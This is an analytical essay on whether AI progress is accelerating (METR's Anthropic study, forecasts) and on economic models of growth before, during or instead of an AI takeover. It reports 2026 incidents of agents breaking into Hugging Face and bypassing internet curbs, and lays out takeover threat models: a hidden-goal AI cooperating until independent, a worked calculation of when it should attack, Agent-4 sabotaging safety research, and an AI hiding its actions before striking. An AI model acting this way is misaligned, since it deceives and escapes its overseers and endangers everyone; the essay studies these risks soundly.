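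The slope has hardly changed since. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated that scores had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the pace had doubled again during those thirteen months, the best score would have passed 180. Epoch's record shows one clear change of slope followed by more than two years of nearly steady growth, without the continual steepening that a singularity would require.

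### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Companies can have much better models than the ones that outsiders test. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied internal data at Anthropic, including scores for three unreleased models, and they published a report on 5 November. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes it at length. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

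Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by its version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

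The forecast for the next year depends on the shape of the curve. If Anthropic's pace has stepped up once, each further year will bring two years of progress at the old rate. On a hyperbola, a pace that doubled within one year would become infinite a year later. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a similar figure in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". One average slope for the period since October 2025 can't distinguish a step from a hyperbola. Three new internal models add little evidence, because Li and colleagues' idealised observer needed to see nine successive doublings.

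The underlying change may also be smaller than it appears. Naam observes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors, which would explain why Epoch's overall frontier stayed on trend. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. METR itself warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison, and that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate the improvement.

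Catching up can't fully explain the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the three internal models were better than any model the public had seen. She also reports that METR considered a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the speed-up, but METR concluded that they couldn't explain why it had lasted.

The public can check little of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed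 that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". The published report is therefore good evidence that informed outsiders came to believe in a large speed-up (METR's team had not expected one, according to thezvi), but much weaker evidence of the speed-up's exact size or cause.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached that threshold. METR's estimates don't clearly contradict this. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. But both numbers are uncertain enough to easily allow for a doubling, and Cotra thought the threshold had probably been crossed.

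In September Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. If that 26% took no time and AI helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would make research only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in research speed would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. This fits Anthropic's statement to METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and to a lesser extent by working alone.

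Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures. In his projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But a share that rose more than 26-fold in six months can rise less than fourfold before reaching 100%, so it can't keep growing at that rate. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate.

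Staff estimates are much higher. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

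OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds on tasks that their staff actually gave it. From these success rates, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He corrected the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Converting the models' index scores into METR horizons gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

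Part of that gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even after accounting for this, a gap of a factor of three or four remains, probably because real work is messier than a test.

A constant gap between tests and real work would not count against acceleration. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both doubled every four months, real work would lag the tests by 20 months. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. He interprets this to mean that AI can do more than before but isn't improving any faster. However, the data cover only five months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which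 would hide some of the gain.

### Pauses in 2026

The growth models assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can, but in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work because of safety problems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it did not restart its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026).

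A second pause at OpenAI was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, so it had at least resumed releases.

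Pauses of this length hardly affect the curve. If capability doubles every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been, a difference far too small to notice in METR's or Epoch's data. In the basic growth law, a complete stop delays all later progress by the length of the stop and changes nothing else. These pauses were also partial. Anthropic finished training two of its three unreleased models between August and October, around the time of its own pause.

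Shelved releases can distort the public record more than the pauses themselves, because outsiders first see a slowdown and then a jump. OpenAI has since published how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen over time. It proposed the measure as a way to monitor the pace of development and urged other companies to publish the same data. Regular figures for unreleased models would show whether a gap between releases was a real pause.

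### Forecasts that moved with the evidence

The AI Futures Project builds acceleration into its forecasts. In its model, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill in choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue), and finally sets off an intelligence explosion. The first milestone, an "automated coder", is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

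The forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In December 2025 the group pushed its dates back, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 he moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

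The April change came partly from METR's newer data and partly from a revised judgement about what an automated coder must be able to do. Kokotajlo had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% success, but he lowered this to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

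In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added methods that don't rely on the time horizon, since nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough. The simplest uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would need an uplift of about 20, so that part would have to grow from 1 to 19. This takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which again gives the spring of 2028. If uplift was only 1.2 in August, reaching 20 would take 33 months, which gives 2029. Between April and August the group's dates moved only slightly earlier, and it judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

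METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. In the group's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

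The group said METR's report was the biggest single influence on this change. The new dates are therefore not separate evidence of acceleration, and they share the report's weaknesses, including its reliance on tasks that are easy to check. Thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Much of the disagreement is about research taste, and the early measurements conflict. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, according to preliminary results from P-Zero Research that the AI Futures Project cited in August. Three months later, METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful. The 2027 dates are much more plausible if the skill P-Zero measured carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

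## Why output could rise before an AI takeover

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025) charts US output per person from 1870 to 2024 and four paths it could take by 2050. The first continues the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to growth for a decade, which makes each American only a few thousand dollars a year better off by 2050. The other two are hypothetical extremes. In a benign singularity, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and output per person soars. In a less benign one, machines overtake human intelligence, become malevolent and eventually cause human extinction, and output per person falls to zero.

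Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas saw little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. Their chart still spread widely. The *Financial Times* cited it and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared it, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* (2026).

An AI system able to wipe out humanity could probably also do much of the world's work, and companies would want to use it for that. The extinction line should therefore rise with the benign line, perhaps for years, and separate from it only when the AI turns against people.

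### An AI that still needs people

The argument for a boom before a takeover starts from AI's dependence on human labour. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and replacements for chips that fail. People still do most of the work of providing these, from mining metals to repairing power lines, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. If a tenth of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would still work after seven years. A power grid failure could stop them all much sooner.

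Suppose an AI has goals that conflict with people's and has hidden them. As long as it depends on people, it gains more by cooperating than by fighting, because companies give useful systems more chips, more access and more freedom to act. In an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains why such an AI might not try to escape from the company that built it. The leading companies control most of the best chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AI systems still inside them. If it stays, it can advise the company's leaders and then the government, until it makes most of the important decisions.

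Cooperating with people also gradually ends an AI's dependence on them. Companies and governments that want growth will ask AI to run mines, power stations and factories, and to build robots for the remaining physical work. An AI needs this automated industry to survive without people, and the same industry produces the boom in the economic models, so output should have risen a great deal by the time the AI can do without people.

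After that, the AI has no practical reason to keep people alive or in charge, though it may have other reasons. The argument explains why a hostile AI would wait, but it doesn't show that AI will be hostile.

Waiting also has to give the AI a better chance of success than attacking at once. Suppose an attack today has a 60% chance of success, and an attack in two years, with robots to maintain everything, has a 95% chance. If people have a 5% chance each year of discovering the AI's plans and shutting it down, waiting succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95², or 86%, so the AI should wait. If the chance of discovery is 25% a year, waiting succeeds only 53% of the time, so the AI should attack now. The risk that the company will replace the AI with a newer system with different goals also makes waiting less attractive. A boom before an attack is therefore most likely when the AI is confident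 that nobody will discover or replace it.

### The takeover in *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* (2025) follows this logic. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional company, see signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

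In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it gains power through ordinary politics and good advice. GDP is already growing rapidly, and the public is optimistic. In hindsight, this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

Most of the boom comes later. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, which by the end of the year produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems negotiate a peace deal that secretly serves their own goals. Most diseases have cures, and people who have lost their jobs live on a luxurious basic income. Trust grows with every week that passes without an attack. In mid-2030, when the robot economy has run out of room, the AI releases biological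 weapons that kill almost everyone.

In this scenario, the boom comes before the attack but mostly after people have lost control. By December 2027 they can no longer change the outcome, and about two and a half years of extraordinary growth follow before the attack. Anyone who waited for a boom before taking the risk seriously would be too late.

In the scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, most of the economy is automated by about 2029. A misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) depends on humans until it has automated enough to survive without them, and could then move against them as early as 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and helped write the scenario, describes the scenario's pace as closer to an 80th-percentile fast case than to the team's median forecast.

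Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland why a superintelligence would wait more than two years to take over. Lifland answered that the AI has little to gain from hurrying and wants to be extremely sure that it can maintain itself. He considers the loss from waiting too small to matter, though some people argue that an ambitious AI would hurry because every year of delay puts a few more galaxies out of reach. The main danger in waiting would be that people take back control, which the AI in the scenario considers extremely unlikely.

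Lifland admitted that this combination is slightly odd, because the AI is very sure it can control people but not yet sure it can live without them. He said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing and didn't feel strongly about it. The two-year gap is therefore a rough guess at how long it takes to build enough robots and factories.

The scenario also makes extinction look more certain than Lifland thinks it is. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, partly because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. An AI that took control and left people alone might never cause output or population to fall, so economic figures could look excellent throughout.

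An AI might also need far fewer people than it seems. Lifland mentions another scenario, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. The survivors then do the work that robots can't yet do. An AI that can force people to cooperate could attack before there is much automated industry, and so before any boom.

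### Takeover before any visible boom

Yudkowsky expects no boom. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he wrote that he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. He thinks world output tends to stay on its trend because regulation and slow adoption hold new technology back. He argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting it approved and distributed takes far longer, so designing vaccines faster would add little to output.

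An AI that builds its own molecular machinery would not face the same obstacles. Yudkowsky also expects a sharp change in behaviour when an AI becomes able to hide its actions completely. If it could hide only 95% of them, it would do nothing suspicious, because the other 5% might give it away. Once it could hide everything, it would attack, and people would see no small attack before the large one, even if its abilities had improved smoothly.

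This answers the argument from dependence only if the AI can replace human industry very quickly and without anyone noticing. Machinery that copies itself from raw materials would make that possible. If the AI needs ordinary mines, chip factories and power stations, it can't build them in secret and has to wait while people help. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a superintelligence could build, and nobody has evidence from a system anywhere near that capable.

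Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argues for an early loss of control without relying on such machinery in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen years before anybody dies. He thinks there is a good chance it comes before growth accelerates, although it could also come at the same time or years later.

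He reasons that one set of AI abilities speeds up the economy after some delay, and another set leads to a loss of control after a different delay. For example, AI able to transform the economy might arrive in 2030 but take five years to spread, so growth would accelerate in 2035. If a more dangerous AI arrived in 2033 and needed one year to gain control, people would lose control in 2034, a year before the boom, even though the economically useful AI came first.

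Kokotajlo gives several reasons why gaining control might take less time than speeding up the whole economy. Faster growth requires developing new products, building factories, outcompeting established firms, and making AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. A political faction, by contrast, could take advice from a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. The AI might not need to win a war or an election. If it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked and that its critics were paranoid, its position would improve with time.

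Kokotajlo offers the European conquests as a precedent. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it does show that a small advantage can bring lasting power long before rapid growth.

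One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating about 30% of the tasks people do, and by then AI might well have mastered the few skills needed for at least one way of taking control. Jones's point about weak links supports this reply, since growth requires AI to do nearly every essential task, whereas an attacker may need to break only one. The AI sector was still under 1% of US GDP in 2025 after years of rapid improvement in AI, which also suggests that economic effects can lag far behind capabilities.

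Kokotajlo's argument also implies that a takeoff can meet Christiano's criterion for being slow, that output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, even if people lose control early. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government builds an AI that is as capable as a human but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to win over its opponents. People lose control near the beginning of the takeoff, which still counts as slow because output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

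His 2020 argument is compatible with *AI 2027*, because people could lose control to an AI without being attacked at the same time. An AI that gains political power early still needs people to run its power stations and build its robots. It could rule through those people during the boom and attack afterwards, or never attack.

### Failed attempts and crackdowns

The argument from dependence assumes a patient AI, but less capable systems may have reasons to act early. Lifland thinks an AI has the strongest reason to escape if it can't pass its goals on to its successor. Such an AI expects the company to replace it within months, so it gains nothing by waiting. It might try to escape even with a poor chance of success, and people might catch it and turn against AI development.

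Growth could then slow before any boom, because governments restrict AI or companies stop using their best systems. A crackdown might also prevent the later catastrophe. In *AI 2027*, the warning signs nearly have this effect. A leaked memo about Agent-4 sets off protests and demands for a pause, and the committee would have decided the other way if two members had changed their votes.

Real warnings have so far led to shorter interruptions, such as OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in. That incident was not an attempted takeover, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to one.

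Yudkowsky doubts that warnings would help much. If an AI avoids bad behaviour because it might be caught, he expects developers to mistake it for a well-behaved one. Even if they recognised the problem and stopped, he thinks somebody else would continue. Crackdowns that remove only the systems that act too early could also backfire, because the systems left in use would be the safe ones and the ones that are good at waiting.

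When several companies are competing, an AI has less chance of controlling everything from inside one of them. Lifland adds that other AI systems could help detect one that has escaped. If companies can reliably tell which systems are misaligned, an untrustworthy AI faces a high risk of exposure and has less reason to wait.

### Losing influence while output rises

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, work and fight. If AI takes over the work, wages fall as a share of income, and governments have less reason to care what citizens want because they can collect their taxes from AI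 companies.

Competition drives this process. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Rich AI companies can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the problem lies in what markets and governments reward.

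Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Total output can grow rapidly in both cases.

A small difference in how fast people's share of output shrinks can determine whether their consumption rises or falls. Suppose that total output grows 30% a year and that people begin by consuming 70% of it. If their share shrinks by 20% a year, their consumption still rises by 4% a year, since 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. After ten years, they consume 48% more than at the start but only about 8% of total output. If their share shrinks by 30% a year instead, their consumption falls by 9% a year, and after ten years it is 61% lower. Total output grows almost fourteenfold in both cases.

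Early gains may not last. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, machines take over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first because work that only people can do becomes more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Wages then collapse before automation is complete, because too many workers compete for the few remaining tasks. A worker in the early years might reasonably conclude that automation was good for wages.

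People could protect their income by owning shares in AI companies or receiving government payments, but it is less clear whether they would keep their influence. In *AI 2027*, people receive a generous income and leaders keep their titles, but AI makes the decisions.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. That assumption may fail, because voters who see their jobs disappearing could force governments to restrict automation, which might end the boom while people still have the power to end it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments and voters will face growing pressure to allow automation, so the timing of any resistance matters.

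### What the extinction line measures

Another problem with the Dallas Fed chart, besides the missing boom, is that it shows output per person, which is total output divided by population. If people die and machines keep producing, total output hardly changes but the population shrinks, so output per person rises. If nobody is left, output per person is undefined because the calculation divides by zero.

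Invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that output and population both start at 100, and that people consume 70 units of output. A boom raises output eightfold and consumption threefold. Then an attack begins, and the machines keep working:

| Stage | Total output | Population | Output per person | People's total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1 | 70 |
| Height of the boom | 800 | 100 | 8 | 210 |
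| 90% of people have died | 900 | 10 | 90 | 21 |
| 99.9% have died | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.21 |
| Extinction | 1,100 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

Output per person rises fastest while people are dying. On the chart, the extinction line would climb far above the benign line and then stop. Of the three economic measures in the table, only people's total consumption falls to zero. Even consumption per person would be misleading, because each survivor in this example still consumes as much as at the height of the boom.

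Output per person could rise even without automated machines. In a standard production formula, output is proportional to K^(1/3)·N^(2/3), where K is the stock of machines and N is the number of workers. If 90% of the workers die and the machines survive, output falls by 78%, but output per person more than doubles because each survivor has ten times as many machines. This assumes that a tenth of the workers can keep everything running. In a real disaster, power failures and missing parts could make output fall faster than population. Output per person could then fall towards zero, as it does on the chart, if production stopped before the last people died. That would require an attack while the machines still depended on people, which a patient AI would avoid.

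It is also unclear what GDP means without people. GDP adds up goods and services at market prices. AI systems that traded with one another might still have prices, but a single AI that planned everything would not need them. The same problem affects Yudkowsky's forecast. He noted that if an AI converting the solar system into its own machinery counts as economic output, then output does double within a year in his scenario, but after everyone has died.

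The shape of the curve therefore depends on both the path and the measure:

| Path | Total output | Output per person | People's total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign singularity | Soars | Soars | Soars |
| Attack after a boom | Soars and may keep rising | Soars, then becomes undefined | Soars, then falls to zero |
| Attack before a boom | Follows the trend, then may soar | Follows the trend, then becomes undefined | Follows the trend, then falls to zero |
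| Failed attempt and crackdown | May rise, then slows or falls | May rise, then slows or falls | May rise, then slows or falls |
| Gradual loss of influence | Soars | Soars | Rises, then may fall |

### What a boom would tell an observer

A boom would be good evidence that AI can do a large share of the world's work and that businesses are using it widely. It would be much weaker evidence of what the AI systems will do next, because a benign singularity, an AI attack and a gradual loss of human influence can all begin with a boom.

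Suppose an observer gives a 60% chance to safe AI, a 20% chance to an attack after a boom, and a 20% chance to an attack before one. Suppose too that safe AI would certainly produce a boom. Several years into a boom without an attack, the observer can rule out the last possibility. The other two would both have produced the same boom so far, so the odds between them are still three to one, and their chances rise to 75% and 25%. The overall chance of an attack has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the chance of an attack after a boom, a danger the boom can hide, has risen from 20% to 25%.

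While AI still needs people, its peaceful behavior is weak evidence of safety, because a hostile AI would behave peacefully too. The evidence is stronger once automated industry can maintain itself, because a hostile AI would then have less reason to wait. But the AI in *AI 2027* waits unusually long to be sure of winning, and most people in the scenario conclude that AI developers have solved the problem of hostile goals.

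The absence of a boom is reassuring only if the argument from dependence is right and an AI needs an automated economy before it can survive alone. Slow growth and few robots would then suggest that it can't yet attack without endangering its own survival. Kokotajlo's argument implies that people could already have lost control, and Yudkowsky's implies that an attack could come at any time once AI is capable enough.

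Other economic figures, like those in Nordhaus's tests, would help more than GDP. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three such indicators but leaves out how easily capital can replace labour, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. Yet that figure comes closest to showing whether machines could operate without people. A narrower measure might be more practical, such as how long data centres, power stations and chip factories could run with no human workers.

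Even good measures of dependence would show only whether an AI could act against people. Evidence about its goals has to come from studying the AI itself. In *AI 2027*, an older AI system called Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research tasks. Noise should make them perform worse, so the improvement is a clue that it may have disrupted an effort to sabotage the work. The committee has this evidence before the boom begins and judges it inconclusive.

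## Models in which growth ends in collapse

An economy can be close to catastrophe without growing any more slowly. Economists describe such danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year, the hazards add up to H = 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe is

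1 − e^(−H)

or about 11%. The result is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. For a probability of 75%, the hazards must add up to about 1.39.

### One history and the average of many

Suppose output starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, until a catastrophe ends all of it at once. The yearly hazard of catastrophe is 1% times output, so it starts at 1% and reaches 30% when output reaches 30. These numbers are only illustrative.

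By the time output has reached Y, the hazards add up to (Y − 1)/30, so

chance of survival = e^(−(Y−1)/30)

Average output across all possible histories, including those that have already ended, is Y multiplied by this chance.

| Year | Output in a surviving history | Hazard per year | Chance of survival | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5% | 89% | 4.0 |
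| 10 | 20 | 20% | 53% | 10.6 |
| 11.3 | 30 | 30% | 38% | 11.4 |
| 13 | 49 | 49% | 20% | 9.8 |
| 15 | 90 | 90% | 5% | 4.6 |

Average output across all histories peaks after about 11 years and then falls, but no single history follows that path. In each one, output grows at 30% a year unless the history fails, and then it drops straight to zero. By year 10, nearly half of all histories have ended, but people in the surviving ones have seen output rise twentyfold without any slowdown.

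Average output across histories grows at the growth rate minus the hazard, so it peaks when the two are equal. If the hazard stayed at 1% a year, the average would grow at 29% a year forever, even though every history would eventually end in catastrophe. A forecast of rising average output can therefore be correct even if extinction is certain.

The jump to zero is a simplification, since machines might keep producing after people have died. A hazard rate also describes accidents better than attacks by an AI that can choose when to act. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider both possibilities. Extinction could follow some time after an AI takeover, either through a random event after a long build-up of risk or because an AI acts once it has gained a new ability.

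### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The numbers below come from the 2023 working paper.

In the simpler of two models, a society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". Another year is worthwhile as long as

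growth rate ≥ risk × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the society should stop when v reaches 10.

The value of life rises with consumption because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. How fast it rises depends on a number economists call γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so well-being has an upper limit.

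| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption, relative to the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the society should not run the AI at all, even at γ = 1.

Jones's other model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when the society adopts AI. Winning could make consumption infinite, but a ceiling on well-being limits how much even that is worth. On a scale where being dead is 0 and life today is 6, the ceiling is 7 when γ = 2. Someone choosing between staying at 6 forever and gambling on 7 should accept a risk of death of at most one in seven, or 14%. Jones's limit is lower, at 7%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway. At γ = 3, the limit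 is 2.6%. Close to γ = 1, it is 93%, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit on acceptable risk rises sharply, to 30% at γ = 2 and 27% at γ = 3. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If the society also gives more weight to the distant future, the limit rises above 90%, because many future generations would live longer too. Without the medical gains, giving more weight to the future lowers the limit, since extinction would destroy more of what the society values.

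These high limits depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and those people should accept less risk. Growiec and Prettner also find that society should pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and perhaps give up AI that can do all human work if the risk can't fall to zero. As in Jones's model, their conclusion can reverse if well-being can rise without limit.

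Jones leaves out safety research, which could make it best to wait until the risk has fallen. His calculation also assumes that a society without AI faces no extinction risk.

### Risk that rises and then falls

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers a world that is already dangerous. If the hazard depends on the level of technology, a society that stops developing at a dangerous level will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Faster progress shortens the time a society spends at each level. In the example above, growth of 60% a year instead of 30% would halve the accumulated hazard by the time output reached 30, and raise the chance of surviving to that point from 38% to 62%. But this helps in the long run only if the hazard eventually falls. In the example it rises without limit, so faster growth can't prevent the catastrophe.

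Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard could fall because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their main model,

hazard = k·B^m·x^n

where k is a constant, B is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying to detect new diseases. The exponent m measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and n measures how strongly a cut in x lowers it.

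At first, people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so they give up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so they give up an increasing share of what they could consume, and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

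They illustrate it with a simulation that begins in about 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and γ is 1.5. (In Jones's simpler model, a total risk of about 8% would be acceptable at that value.) The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now, and then declines. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe from today onward is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, even though it would make the next few years more dangerous.

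In this simulation, safety slows long-run consumption growth to 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%. The hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

### When safety doesn't catch up

Even if society chooses the best policy, the hazard may fall too slowly or not at all. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption remains so valuable that people never give up enough of it for safety. At γ = 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. The hazards add up without limit, like Moravec's sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so a catastrophe is certain.

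If n is no larger than m, people can't lower the hazard even by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* similarly concluded that a catastrophe is unavoidable if risk rises too steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too quickly.

Growth must also continue. If technology stops improving while the hazard is above zero, a catastrophe becomes certain. Growth that continues but slows too much has the same effect, because the hazard then falls too slowly.

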